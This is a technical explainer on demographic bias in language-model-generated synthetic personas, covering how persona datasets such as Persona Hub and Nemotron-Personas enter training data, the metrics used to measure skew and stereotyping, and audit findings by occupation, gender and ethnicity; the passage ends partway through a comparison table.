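# Bias in AI-Generated Personas and What Happens When Models Train on Them

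## Synthetic personas and how they become training data

A synthetic persona is a language model's description of an invented person, written as a list of attributes, a narrative, or both. Companies and researchers produce them by the million to stand in for users, survey respondents or job applicants. The invented people often differ from real populations in who they are and how the text describes them. Developers then train other models on much of this text.

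*Generating the Modal Worker* (van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) audited four models with the prompt "Generate a profile for:", followed by an occupation and "in the United States". Each reply had to contain a name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography, so the model had to choose everything about the person except their occupation and country. A single profile reveals little, since some engineers are women and some are men, but a large set of profiles can be compared with the real workforce. The audit collected 10,000 profiles per occupation from three of the models and 1,000 from the fourth, each in a fresh session so that earlier profiles could not affect later ones. Women make up 78% of the engineers in the profiles from Google's Gemini 2.5, compared with 15% in US labour statistics.

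### How a model fills in the blanks

Given a piece of text, a language model computes the probability that each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary comes next. To produce a profile, software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each choice constrains the later ones. If the name comes first and is Emily, the gender field will almost certainly be "female", and the biography will fit both.

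The software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, which is called sampling. A setting called temperature controls how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. The software divides the model's raw scores by the temperature *T* before converting them to probabilities, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescaling the results to sum to 1.

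Suppose a model assigns a nurse persona an 80% probability of being female and 20% of being male. At a temperature of *T* = 1, the split stays at 80 to 20. At *T* = 2 it flattens to 67 to 33, and at *T* = 0.5 it sharpens to 94 to 6. At *T* = 0.1, a value developers choose when they want nearly the same answer every time, the odds of "female" exceed a million to one, so the model can generate thousands of nurses without a single man.

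The probabilities themselves come from training, which adjusts the model's internal numbers (its weights) in several stages:

- **Pretraining** uses a vast body of text, much of it from the web. The weights shift so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Most of a model's associations between jobs, names and genders presumably start here.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** continues the same process on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good answers, so that the model responds to requests instead of merely continuing the text.
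- **Preference training** uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method, makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. It measures the change against a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, which limits how far the model drifts.

Fine-tuning and preference training are part of what developers call post-training, which often also includes reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program or another model scores the model's answers, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

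### What people use personas for

Long before language models, designers wrote personas by hand to keep a typical customer in mind while they built a product. *Tag-First* (Garrido-Muñoz, Martínez-Santiago and Montejo-Ráez, 2025) points out that handwritten personas take time to write and can carry their writers' stereotypes. Language models save that time. *Creating and Evaluating Personas Using Generative AI* (2025) reviewed 81 articles and found that 41 used data from real users, 26 used synthetic data and 14 used a mixture.

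Social scientists and market researchers give a model a persona and ask it to answer survey questions as that person would. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) describes groups of these simulated respondents, called "silicon samples", as a complement to human samples, with applications from political science to clinical psychology. *MatrAIx* (2026) offers 8.3 billion persona records, roughly one for every living human, under a scheme of 1,290 attributes. Software agents take on these personas to fill in questionnaires and to try out chatbots, websites and apps. If the personas are skewed and include too few people from some group, the poll will underrepresent that group too.

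Researchers also use personas to test AI systems. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that monitor websites and inboxes, fills its ten simulated environments with 100 invented users, among them Chris Taylor, 29, a product associate in San Francisco. Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues build personas to check whether systems such as CV screeners and loan evaluators treat groups differently. *Persona Generators* (2026) produces unusual users to stress-test products, and advises that personas should complement, not replace, human participants in studies of human behaviour.

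Developers also use personas to generate training data. When they need a million varied examples, they put a different persona into each prompt.

### Persona Hub and Nemotron-Personas

Without a persona as a seed, a model asked for 10,000 customer queries will return variations on a handful of imagined customers, according to Meyer and Corneil's *Designing Nemotron-Personas*, a developer note from the chip maker NVIDIA. Asking for a maths problem suited to a bus driver yields a different problem from asking for one suited to a pharmacist.

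*Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024), from the Chinese company Tencent, took this idea to an extreme. Its collection, Persona Hub, holds a billion short descriptions of people, equal in number to about 13% of humanity. The team created them by showing a model a text from the web and asking who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it (*Personas with Attitudes*, 2024). They then used the personas to generate maths and logic problems, user instructions, factual texts and game characters. In the Tencent paper's main result, a small model (7 billion weights) fine-tuned on 1.07 million maths problems generated from personas scored 64.9% on the MATH benchmark, matching a preview version of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo.

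Ge and colleagues wanted variety, and their method doesn't match the mix of personas to any real population. The mix depends on which pages the web contains and which readers a model infers for them. This hardly matters for generating maths problems, but persona collections get reused for other purposes. *Polypersona* (2025) cut a public subset of 200,000 Persona Hub personas to several thousand and used them to generate survey responses.

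NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas, now widely used in training, takes the opposite approach. Its pipeline draws age, sex, occupation and location from census statistics before any language model is involved. The US edition appeared in June 2025. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) gives its size as one million records, while *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (NVIDIA, 2025) gives it as six million personas, apparently because each record contains several descriptions of the same person. By August 2026 the collection had ten regional datasets and 410,000 downloads. NVIDIA (2025) promotes the US data as a way to reduce bias and prevent model collapse, in which models trained repeatedly on generated data lose rare content and then quality.

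Census figures determine only part of each person, though. As Meyer and Corneil describe it, a language model receives the sampled facts plus a personality profile and writes the cultural background, skills, career goals and hobbies. A second call turns these into nine descriptions of the person, including as a worker, a patient and a traveller. The model has instructions to avoid stereotypes, but correct proportions don't ensure that it does. A dataset can contain the right number of female electricians and still give them different ambitions from the male ones.

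### Three routes into training

**Deliberate synthetic datasets.** Developers now use model-generated text at every stage of training. Greco and colleagues note that rewritten and augmented web text commonly contributes tens of billions to trillions of tokens to pretraining. In post-training, developers use generated instructions, preferences and worked reasoning to teach models new behaviour.

Personas enter training data in two ways. Sometimes the persona is itself the training text. NVIDIA, for example, combined persona records into very long documents to train its language model Nemotron 3 Super. More often, the persona is used to generate the training text. In the same model's tool-use data, one model plays a user with a given persona while another plays the assistant, and their conversation becomes the training example. The persona's attributes then shape the text without being labeled,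 so a later check of the dataset for skewed demographics could easily miss them.

Personas can help turn a small set of examples into a much larger one. The Japanese firm NTT DATA used 450 legal examples and the Japanese personas to make more than 138,000 training examples for its model tsuzumi 2. Fine-tuning on synthetic data raised the model's accuracy at answering questions from 15.3% to 79.3%, a gain large enough to explain why developers accept the risks.

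In distillation, developers fine-tune a model to reproduce answers collected from another, often stronger, model (the source model). The new model is meant to pick up the source model's habits, and it picks up the unwanted ones too.

This route overlaps with the first, and it can involve models from several companies. NVIDIA (2026) used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to write the Singapore edition of its personas. The American research institute Ai2 used NVIDIA's US personas to generate about 220,000 instruction records for each fine-tuning mixture of its Olmo 3 Think models. A bias in one developer's model can therefore reach models whose developers never used it directly. Bias inheritance is the term for a model taking on a bias from synthetic data in a single round of training.

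People publish model-written text online, and the next web crawl collects it for pretraining, whether or not anyone intended that.

In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) used 33 monthly samples of Internet Archive pages, from August 2022 to May 2025, to estimate how much text online is AI-generated. They took the earliest archived copy of each page, kept the longest paragraph if it was in English and had at least 100 words, and ran it through Pangram, a commercial detector. By mid-2025 the detector classed roughly 35% of newly published websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted, up from none before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. On average, two of these sites were 33% more similar in meaning than two human-written ones.

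The 35% covers only new sites. A full crawl also includes old pages, so its share is lower. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages in all languages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on. After correcting for the detectors' errors, they estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share has risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since early 2025. It ranges from 11.6% of pages on the most central sites to 27.5% in the least connected group, which few other sites link to.

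Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) reports a much lower figure, 10% of English-language pages in July 2026, though over a third of those published since ChatGPT's release. Pew used the same archive and one of the same detectors, but it did not correct for detector errors. It also looked for pages written or substantially edited by AI, whereas Visokay and colleagues count any page with AI-edited text. These differences may explain much of the gap, but the gap is wide enough to leave the overall level uncertain, although the upward trend is clear.

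None of these studies counts personas, and developers filter their crawls, so the share of AI text on the web can't be taken as the share in any training set. Dolezal and colleagues expect this text to affect pretraining but mostly not post-training, which relies on newly generated data. This does little to reduce the concern about persona bias, because the first two routes bring personas into training through newly generated data.

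### What counts as bias

Generated personas can be biased in two ways. The make-up of the generated population can differ systematically from a reference distribution, which is the real or ideal population used for comparison. The text can also describe members of different groups in systematically different ways, for instance by emphasizing caring in women's biographies and achievement in men's.

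Underrepresentation and overrepresentation can each do harm through portrayal alone. People who do not see others like themselves in a profession are less likely to think it is open to them, according to research that van der Linden and colleagues cite. Overrepresentation can also mislead. An earlier Gemini image generator, set to produce diverse people, drew Nazi soldiers as people of colour.

In a harm of allocation, by contrast, someone fails to get a job, a loan or a service. Personas can contribute to such harms only through another system, either one that trained on skewed text or one that passed a test on skewed personas. The second route has a well-known precedent in face analysis. The 2018 audit *Gender Shades*, which Garrido-Muñoz and colleagues use as a warning, found that commercial systems had error rates of up to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned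 men. These failures had gone unnoticed because standard test sets contained few darker-skinned women.

Whether a population counts as skewed depends on the reference distribution, and researchers mostly choose between actual statistics and an equal split. Women made up 87.8% of US registered nurses in 2024, according to Data USA's *Registered nurses*. A set of 1,000 generated nurses that included 878 women would therefore match the workforce but overrepresent women by 38 percentage points relative to an equal split. A set of 500 women and 500 men would match an equal split but underrepresent women by the same amount relative to the workforce. Some outputs are skewed by both measures. Gemini's engineers are 78% women, which is 63 points above the labour statistics and 28 above an equal split.

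Neither standard is neutral. Van der Linden and colleagues treat labour statistics as a description of the workforce, not an ideal, because a model that matches them also reproduces whatever inequality produced them. The US figures also record only men and women, so they cannot be used to check whether a model leaves out non-binary people. An equal split depends on how many groups the analyst lists. Each ethnic group should get 25% if there are four groups and 20% if there are five, and neither split resembles any actual workforce.

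Whether personas should match real proportions or be split equally depends on what they are for. A simulated survey of American nurses needs the real proportions of men and women, but an equal split works better for testing whether a CV screener treats male and female nurses alike, because that test needs plenty of both.

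## How bias in generated people is measured

The simplest way to measure bias in a set of personas is to count the members of each group and calculate the percentage-point difference between the group's share of the set and its share of the reference distribution. Researchers also measure how strongly a persona's attributes are associated with each other, which words describe which groups, and how a model behaves after training on such text. These measures can give conflicting results for the same model, so a statement that bias rose or fell means little unless it specifies the measure.

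### Counting attributes

Percentage points are easy to read, but they hide how large a change is relative to the group's original share. A group that falls from 60% to 51% and a group that falls from 10% to 1% both lose nine points, but the smaller group has lost 90% of its share. Gaps in opposite directions also cancel out when averaged. A model that writes too many female engineers and too few female electricians can have an average gap of zero.

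Variety needs a separate measure. In modal generation, a model gives nearly every persona for a prompt the same attribute. In distributional generation, it spreads personas across groups. The share of the commonest category is a quick check: at 100%, every nurse has the same gender. Shannon entropy takes all the categories into account:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here *p* is a group's share, and the sum runs over all groups. If 20% of a model's engineers are women, the entropy is −(0.2 × log₂ 0.2 + 0.8 × log₂ 0.8), or 0.72 bits. If 99% of its nurses are women, the entropy is 0.08 bits. The maximum, reached only with an equal split, is 1 bit for two groups and 2 bits for four. Real occupations are often lopsided too, so van der Linden and colleagues compare the entropy of each set of profiles with that of the real occupation.

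Entropy doesn't depend on which group is in the majority, so a population with badly wrong proportions can still score well. The engineers Gemini generated are 78% women, which gives an entropy of 0.76 bits. Real US engineers are 15% women, which gives 0.61 bits, so Gemini's engineers count as slightly more varied than the real ones.

Chance matters mainly in small samples. When the true share is 80%, the standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) is about 7 percentage points with 30 personas and 0.4 with 10,000.

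Official categories also complicate the comparison, because US labour statistics treat Hispanic ethnicity as separate from race. One worker can count as both Hispanic and white, so the shares for an occupation can add up to more than 100%. For cooks they add up to about 133%, which implies that roughly a third of cooks fall under more than one label. The models in van der Linden and colleagues' audit could assign several labels but did so for fewer than 1% of personas. If a model generated exactly the right cooks but gave each a single label, its shares would still total about 33 points less than the official ones. Some of the shortage of white workers in the audit may therefore come from labelling people who are both Hispanic and white as Hispanic only.

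### Separating a general shift from exaggerated stereotypes

A list of gaps for 41 occupations is hard to interpret, and two different patterns can produce it. A systematic shift means a group is too common or too rare across occupations in general. Stereotype exaggeration means occupations already skewed towards a group look even more skewed. For example, a model that generated 2% women for an occupation that is actually 10% women, and 98% for one that is actually 90% women, would exaggerate strongly without any overall shift.

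Van der Linden and colleagues separate the two patterns with a regression, a method they take from earlier audits of image search. They fit a curve that predicts a group's generated share in each occupation from its real share:

ln(g / (1 − g)) = α + β(r − m)

In this equation, *g* is the group's share of the generated profiles, *r* is its share of the real workforce, and *m* is the median of the real shares. The left-hand side is the log-odds of *g*, which keeps every predicted share between 0% and 100%.

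In the median occupation, *r* equals *m*, so the prediction depends only on the intercept α. With all four models pooled, α for women is −0.85, which converts to a predicted share of 29.9%. Women make up about 36% of workers in the median occupation, so the systematic shift is −6.1 points.

The slope β describes how fast the generated share rises with the real one. Its raw value is hard to interpret because it relates log-odds to a plain share. Near a 50% share, a model that matched the workforce perfectly would have a β of about 4. The audit therefore converts β to a scale on which 1 means parity and reports the deviation from 1. For women the deviation is +0.17, a mild exaggeration. A converted slope below 1 normally means that the model softens stereotypes, but it can also mean that the model generates almost nobody from the group in any occupation. Van der Linden and colleagues give the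 second explanation for the deviation of −0.89 for Black workers.

The size and even the direction of the shift depend on how the curve is fitted. The audit's preferred method, robust regression, gives less weight to unusual occupations and puts Gemini's share of women in the median occupation 7.6 points below the real share. The coefficients from an ordinary regression, which the paper also publishes, put it about 1.4 points above. The result also depends on whether the models are pooled. Three of the four overrepresent women in the median occupation by 7 to 11 points when fitted separately, but the pooled fit shows women underrepresented.

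The published significance levels make these estimates look more certain than they are. For women in Gemini's profiles, the standard error of α is 0.247 in the ordinary regression and 0.005 in the robust one. The robust errors are several times larger for DeepSeek, which supplied a tenth as many profiles as Gemini, so the robust calculation probably counts every profile as separate evidence. But 10,000 nearly identical profiles of nurses provide little evidence about how a model treats occupations in general. There are only 41 observations for that question, so the larger errors from the ordinary regression are the better guide.

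### The Persona Brainstorm Audit

*When LLMs Imagine People* (Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost, 2026) measures bias without using official statistics. Its Persona Brainstorm Audit uses a statistic called Cramér's V to measure how well one attribute of a persona predicts another.

Take 100 women and 100 men, each either a nurse or an engineer, with 100 people in each job. If gender had no bearing on occupation, there would be 50 people in each of the four combinations. Suppose instead that 75 of the women are nurses and 75 of the men are engineers, so that every combination is 25 people away from the expected 50. The chi-squared statistic, χ², squares each difference, divides it by the expected count and adds up the results: 4 × 25² / 50 = 50. Cramér's V is then

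V = √(χ² / (n × min(k − 1, r − 1)))

where *n* is the number of personas and *k* and *r* are the numbers of categories in the two attributes. In the example V = √(50 / 200) = 0.5. A value of 0 means no association and 1 means the strongest possible one.

The threshold for a large V depends on the number of categories. If the attribute with fewer categories has four, the threshold is 0.29. Cao and colleagues rescale V so that this threshold is always 1. They call scores from 0.66 to 1 high and scores above 1 very high.

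The team prompted nine OpenAI models and three from the French company Mistral to "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles" and collected 10,000 profiles from each model. They paired each of four identity attributes (name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation) with each of four social ones (class, education, occupation and main interest), which gave 16 scores per model.

Newer models did not do better. The average score fell from 0.80 for GPT-3.5 to 0.71 for GPT-4 and 0.68 for GPT-4o, the lowest of all, then rose to 0.84 for GPT-4.1 and 0.95 for GPT-5. Model size did not reliably predict the score either. The smallest model scored lowest in the GPT-5 and Mistral families, but the largest scored lowest in the GPT-4.1 family.

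Names were the strongest predictors, with an average score of 1.20 when paired with occupation. Ethnicity paired with occupation averaged 1.09. Gender was closely tied to occupation and interests but only weakly to education and class. Male personas were concentrated in engineering, business and manual work, and female personas in creative and caring jobs. Non-binary personas had the narrowest range of jobs. Mistral-medium put 57% of them in creative and design work, and GPT-5 mini put 41% in IT. Lesbian, gay and bisexual personas were also concentrated in creative work in nearly every model.

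Measuring attributes in combination showed differences that did not appear when each was measured alone. Although the scores for gender and class were low to medium, six of the models often generated bisexual men as lower class, while distributing gay and heterosexual men more evenly across classes.

Cao and colleagues also compared men's and women's jobs directly. They calculated the percentage of men and the percentage of women who worked in each occupational category, then added up the absolute differences. The total, which can range from 0 to 200, was 54 for GPT-4 and GPT-5 nano and 90 for Mistral-medium.

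Cramér's V measures association, not error. Gender and occupation are associated in real life, so an accurate copy of the workforce would also score well above zero. Women make up 86% of nurses in GPT-5's profiles, close to the real 87.8%, and 98% in GPT-4o's, even though GPT-4o has the better average score. A low score is a good sign when attributes should vary independently, as in a fairness test, but not when the goal is to simulate a population.

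The scores also depend on how ethnicity labels were merged. The number of labels varied widely, from 18 in Mistral-medium's profiles to 1,128 in GPT-5's. The researchers had GPT-5 merge them into six categories, and people then checked the result. GPT-5 therefore helped define the categories used to audit it, and its choices affected its own profiles far more than Mistral-medium's.

As a check on whether the scores match human judgment, nine people compared charts of gender and occupation from GPT-5 mini (score 1.13) and GPT-5 nano (0.78), without knowing which model was which. All nine rated GPT-5 mini exactly one step worse on a four-step scale. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it covers one pair of models and the raters were told to look for clustering, which is what the score measures.

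### Finding the words that mark a group

Counts miss differences in how a model describes each group. In *Marked Personas*, Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023) look for these differences without deciding beforehand which words are stereotypes. Their method is based on markedness, the linguistic idea that speakers leave a default unstated and label departures from it. For example, American texts mention race more often for people who aren't white. Marked words are those that distinguish texts about one group from texts about a group treated as the default.

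"Marked Personas" generated 2,700 personas with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself." The personas covered 15 combinations of five ethnic groups and three genders, and the paper treated white people and men as the defaults.

Simply comparing how often each word appears would put rare words at the top of the list, since a word used three times in one set and never in the other has an infinite ratio. Cheng and colleagues therefore borrow a formula from political science that adds background counts to both sides, known as log-odds with an informative Dirichlet prior:

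δ = ln[(y₁ + a) / (n₁ + A − y₁ − a)] − ln[(y₂ + a) / (n₂ + A − y₂ − a)]

For each set of texts, *y* is the number of times the word appears and *n* is the total number of words. The background consists of the other texts in the dataset, in which the word appears *a* times among *A* words. Dividing δ by its approximate standard error gives a z-score:

z = δ / √(1 / (y₁ + a) + 1 / (y₂ + a))

Suppose "resilience" appears 30 times in 10,000 words about Black women, twice in 10,000 words about white people and 10 times in a background of 10,000 words. The raw counts differ by a factor of 15. After the background counts are added to both groups, the odds differ by a factor of 3.3, δ is 1.21 and z is 3.7. A word that appears three times in the first group, never in the second and once in the background has a z of only 1.2.

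Words with a z-score above 1.96 pass the test. For a group such as Black women, a word must pass against both white personas and men's personas, which helps exclude words that distinguish only women or only Black people. The cutoff is lenient when many words are tested. Among 1,000 words with no real difference, about 25 would pass any single comparison by chance, so a word that barely passes is weak evidence.

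Cheng and colleagues tested the result in two other ways. They removed pronouns and explicit references to race and gender, then trained a simple classifier to identify the group from the remaining words. It was right 96% of the time for GPT-4's personas and 92% for GPT-3.5's, so the groups' descriptions clearly differ, even if there are doubts about individual words. They also compared word distributions using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which picked out many of the same words.

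The method is limited because the analyst has to choose the default group in advance and every prompt names the identity. *Language models generate widespread intersectional biases* argues that naming identities misses much of everyday use, in which people encounter bias without having mentioned race or gender. Marked words can show how a model writes about a Black woman when the prompt asks for one, but not when it would write about one without being asked.

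### Sentiment, similarity and model judges

Sentiment analysis is faster but cruder. VADER, a widely used tool, scores text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). In Cheng and colleagues' study, GPT-4's personas averaged 0.83 and GPT-3.5's averaged 0.93, and none of the main marked words was negative, so an auditor who looked only for hostile language would find almost nothing wrong.

Positive words can still stereotype people. Repeatedly praising one group for its resilience limits its members to stories of hardship and makes that hardship seem normal. In GPT-3.5's personas, "independent" was a marked word only for women. Cheng and colleagues suspect that such words come from attempts to reduce bias, but argue that they backfire because singling out women as independent implies that independence is unusual in a woman.

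Counting words from a stereotype lexicon, a fixed list of words associated with a group, can give a misleading measure of bias. Cheng and colleagues counted words from published lists and found more of them in AI-generated personas than in descriptions people had written from the same prompt. But GPT-3.5's white personas contained more words from the list of Black stereotypes than its Black personas did. The list includes "tall" and "athletic", which the model also used for white men.

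Trained classifiers can judge whole sentences instead of single words, but they have their own biases. According to research that Cao and colleagues cite, toxicity and sentiment classifiers disproportionately flag African-American English. If such a classifier gives one group's personas worse scores, the classifier's bias may be the cause.

Embedding similarity measures how alike texts are. A model converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The usual comparison is cosine similarity, (a · b) / (|a| |b|), which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. If personas of one group are more similar to each other than personas of another, the model writes about that group more uniformly, but similarity alone isn't enough to tell why. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Language Models*, used similarity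 only to choose which of 10,800 texts from Meta's Llama 2 models to read. They read the most repetitive sets and found enough variety to rule out that the models kept writing the same text.

Researchers can also use a language model as a judge, giving it a persona and a scoring guide and asking for a rating. The judge can recognise stereotypes that no word list contains. But it may have learned the same associations from the same web text as the source model, in which case it will not flag a persona that follows them. This risk is greatest when the judge and source are the same model. Using a judge from another company offers limited protection, because van der Linden and colleagues found similar biases in models from four companies.

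One way to test a model judge for bias is to change only the name or pronouns in a text and see whether the rating changes. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, did this on a huge scale with the names of politicians, countries and companies. Each sentence contained enough evidence to settle the right label, but the name still affected the labels across 16 models, with Western countries and companies getting more favourable ones. Models that judge personas need the same test, along with a comparison against human ratings.

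### Measures taken on a trained model

Bias amplification is an increase in a measured bias from the training data to the model, or from one round of training to the next. The most direct way to measure it in a model trained on synthetic text is to have the model write new personas and apply the same measure to them as to the training data. If 80% of the nurses in the data are women and 90% of the model's nurses are, the bias, measured as distance from an equal split, has grown by 10 percentage points. Other measures test the model on a different task, so they can show a change in the model, but their results can't be directly compared with counts in the data.

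**The equal-opportunity gap** applies when the model classifies people, for example by working out someone's occupation from their biography. It is the difference between two groups in how often the model recognises true cases:

gap = P(model answers "surgeon" | surgeon, woman) − P(model answers "surgeon" | surgeon, man)

If the model recognises 140 of 200 female surgeons and 170 of 200 male ones, the gap in recognition rates is 70% − 85%, or −15 percentage points. This is close to a harm of allocation, since a recruiter's search tool with such a gap would overlook qualified women more often than qualified men. The measure doesn't count false alarms, where the model labels someone a surgeon who isn't one. It would also give a gap of zero for a model that recognised no surgeons.

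**The likelihood gap** compares the probabilities that a model assigns to two versions of a text:

gap = ln P(version A) − ln P(version B)

If a model gives "she" a probability of 8% and "he" 2% after "The nurse said that", the gap between their log-probabilities is ln 4, or 1.39. For longer texts, researchers usually divide each log-probability by the number of tokens so that length doesn't determine the result. The measure needs no sampling and can detect small changes between rounds, but it requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold.

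**CrowS-Pairs** is a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024), in an earlier version of *Bias in Language Models*, give an example in which people who live in either "trailer parks" or "mansions" are alcoholics. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model finds the stereotypical sentence more likely:

score = 100 × (pairs in which the stereotypical sentence scores higher) / (all pairs)

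A score of 50 means no overall preference. The benchmark was designed for models that fill in missing words. For these models, a sentence's score is the sum of ln P(word | rest of the sentence) over the words that both versions share. For models that write from left to right, researchers generally compare the probabilities of the whole sentences. The benchmark counts only which version the model favours in each pair, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. A model with no language ability would also score about 50, so a score moving towards 50 over repeated rounds of training could mean that the model is becoming less biased or that it is losing its language ability.

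### Whether standard tests predict realistic behaviour

Developers rely on short tests of this kind. Anthropic and Google, for example, have reported results on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about stereotypes. Lum and colleagues examined whether short tests can predict bias in longer, more realistic writing. They call tests that use such writing RUTEd evaluations, for "realistic use and tangible effects".

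In the short test, the team gave a model the beginning of a sentence, such as "accountant is", and compared the total probability that the next word was one of 11 male words with the total for 11 female words. The realistic tasks were to write bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, short user personas, and reading exercises for English learners. For each of 40 occupations, the team generated 30 or 64 texts per task, depending on the model, and classified each text as male or female by its pronouns.

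They scored every task in three ways, each an average over occupations:

- **Neutrality** is the absolute difference between the male and female shares.
- **Skew** is the male share minus the female share.
- **Stereotype** is the share that fits the occupation's real majority minus the share that doesn't.

Three invented models show how differently the scores can behave:

| What the model generates | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
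|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses 95% women, engineers 95% men | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Nurses 95% men, engineers 95% women | 0.9 | 0 | −0.9 |
| Only women in both jobs | 1 | −1 | 0 |

The short test poorly predicted results on the realistic tasks. For user personas, its rank correlation with the realistic results was −0.25 for neutrality, 0.54 for skew and −0.36 for stereotype. (A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and −1 when the order is reversed.) The average across all three tasks and three scores was 0.12. The middle-sized Llama 2 model was the least biased of the three sizes on the short test's neutrality score, but the best size varied on the realistic tasks. When Lum and colleagues used the short test to pick the least biased of all the models, the choice was wrong for all nine combinations of task and score.

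Results on one realistic task didn't predict results on another either. Average correlations between the tasks ranged from 0.04 to 0.18, so even a test based on bedtime stories would be a poor way to choose a model for writing personas.

Only seven models had results on both kinds of test, though, because the team couldn't get next-word probabilities for GPT-4 and Mixtral. With so few models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant, so the study could have missed a moderately useful test. The models are also old now, and the 2025 version adapts just one standard test. The 2024 version also used pronoun questions from another benchmark, WinoBias, and again found no correspondence. The results give no reason to trust short tests as a substitute for examining generated personas, but they don't prove that every such test is useless.

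Elbouanani and colleagues got a more favourable result. They compared bias scores from model-written sentences with scores from real news articles, social media posts, financial texts and fact-checked statements. For one large model, Llama 3 70B, the correlations were between 0.88 and 0.98. This is compatible with the earlier findings because Lum and colleagues changed the task, while Elbouanani and colleagues changed only the source of the text. Artificial text can evidently work well if the model performs the same task on it as in real use. However, the real sentences had lost some natural detail, because GPT-5.1 had rewritten them to remove clues such as gender and location.

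Prompt wording affects results even within a single task. Lum and colleagues tried ten wordings of each test on the Llama 2 models and found that results varied more with wording on the short test than on any of the realistic tasks. Van der Linden and colleagues used a single prompt throughout. They suggest comparing "a typical engineer" with "a random engineer", but providers have since withdrawn some of the models they audited, so the comparison can't be run on all of them.

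When Cao and colleagues told the models to act as experts in user research, most scores and rankings changed little. Telling them to represent diversity and avoid stereotypes did not significantly improve any of the 16 scores, but it did change the models' rankings. For gender and occupation, the correlation between the rankings under the original prompt and under this one was −0.03, so the least biased model under one prompt could not be expected to be the least biased under the other.

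## Which people the models generate

The audit by van der Linden and colleagues is the most detailed study of which people models generate when a prompt names only an occupation and a country. It covers 41 US occupations and four models: OpenAI's GPT-4, Google's Gemini 2.5, Mistral-medium, and DeepSeek V3.1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The paper reports more than 1.5 million personas, although the numbers it gives for each model and occupation add up to about 1.27 million. It compares the personas with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

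### Mostly one gender per job

The models usually gave nearly all profiles in an occupation the same gender. In the median occupation, the share of profiles with the same gender was 100% for DeepSeek and Mistral, 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini. Gemini's share exceeded 90% in 20 of the 41 occupations. Average entropy, a measure of variety, was 0.15 bits for Mistral, 0.30 for GPT-4 and 0.45 for Gemini, with DeepSeek between Mistral and GPT-4. The real workforce averaged 0.66 bits.

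The models usually gave an occupation the same majority gender it has in reality, but in 27 of the 164 combinations of occupation and model (16%), they reversed it. Twenty of these reversals gave women the majority in jobs that men mostly hold. All four models made most chefs women, with shares from 59% to 100%, although women are 23% of real chefs. Three of the four did the same for doctors (46% women in reality) and chemists (36%). Gemini produced ten of the reversals, including engineers, who were mostly women in its profiles, and software developers, who were 85% women in its profiles but are 20% women in the workforce.

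The models also nearly removed the gender pay gap within jobs. In the 25 occupations where official statistics allow a comparison, the median gap is $7,592 a year in men's favour. In the generated personas, it was zero for three of the models and $750 for Gemini. Real male software developers earn about $14,000 more than female ones, but three models gave both the same salary. The comparison includes only occupations for which a model generated both men and women, between 11 and 24 per model. It also measures pay gaps only within occupations, so a generated population would still have an overall gap if its women worked in lower-paid jobs.

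### Race and ethnicity

The profiles varied more by race than by gender. The most common racial group made up 97% of DeepSeek's profiles in the median occupation, 86% of Mistral's, 79% of GPT-4's and 62% of Gemini's. Gemini's profiles were nearly as racially varied as the workforce, with an average entropy of 1.26 bits compared with 1.32, while the other three models averaged between 0.62 and 0.83. But Gemini's share of white workers was the least accurate of the four, at 44 percentage points too low in the median occupation.

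In some jobs, nearly all the generated personas have the same ethnicity. All four models overstated the Hispanic share of housekeepers by roughly 48 percentage points. About half of real housekeepers are Hispanic, compared with 99.9% of those Gemini generated. Mistral overstated the Asian share of biologists by 87 points and understated the white share by 84, making a largely white profession almost entirely Asian. DeepSeek overstated the Asian share of librarians by 82 points.

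The most consistent finding is that the models generate almost no Black workers. Black workers make up about 11% of the workforce in the median occupation, but the pooled regression puts their share of the profiles at 0.3%. The share stays low however the curve is fitted, and the ordinary regressions give 2.2% for Gemini and less than 1% for each of the other models. The Black workers who appear are concentrated in a few jobs, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's profiles.

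The paper also describes a near-complete erasure of mixed-race identity, because the share of profiles with more than one label is 10 to 40 percentage points below the official baseline. But that baseline mostly reflects Hispanic workers who also report a race, according to an appendix. The official tables don't count people who are both Black and white, for example, so the audit can't show how badly the models underrepresent them.

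### Why the averages and the regression disagree

The audit gives two estimates of how far each group is from its real share, and they don't match:

| Group | Average gap across occupations | Gap in the median occupation, models pooled | Gap in the median occupation, by model |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 | −44.3 to −17.7 |
| Black | −9 | −10.8 | −11.1 to −10.6 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | −0.5 to +12.5 |
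| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | −4.1 to +12.6 |
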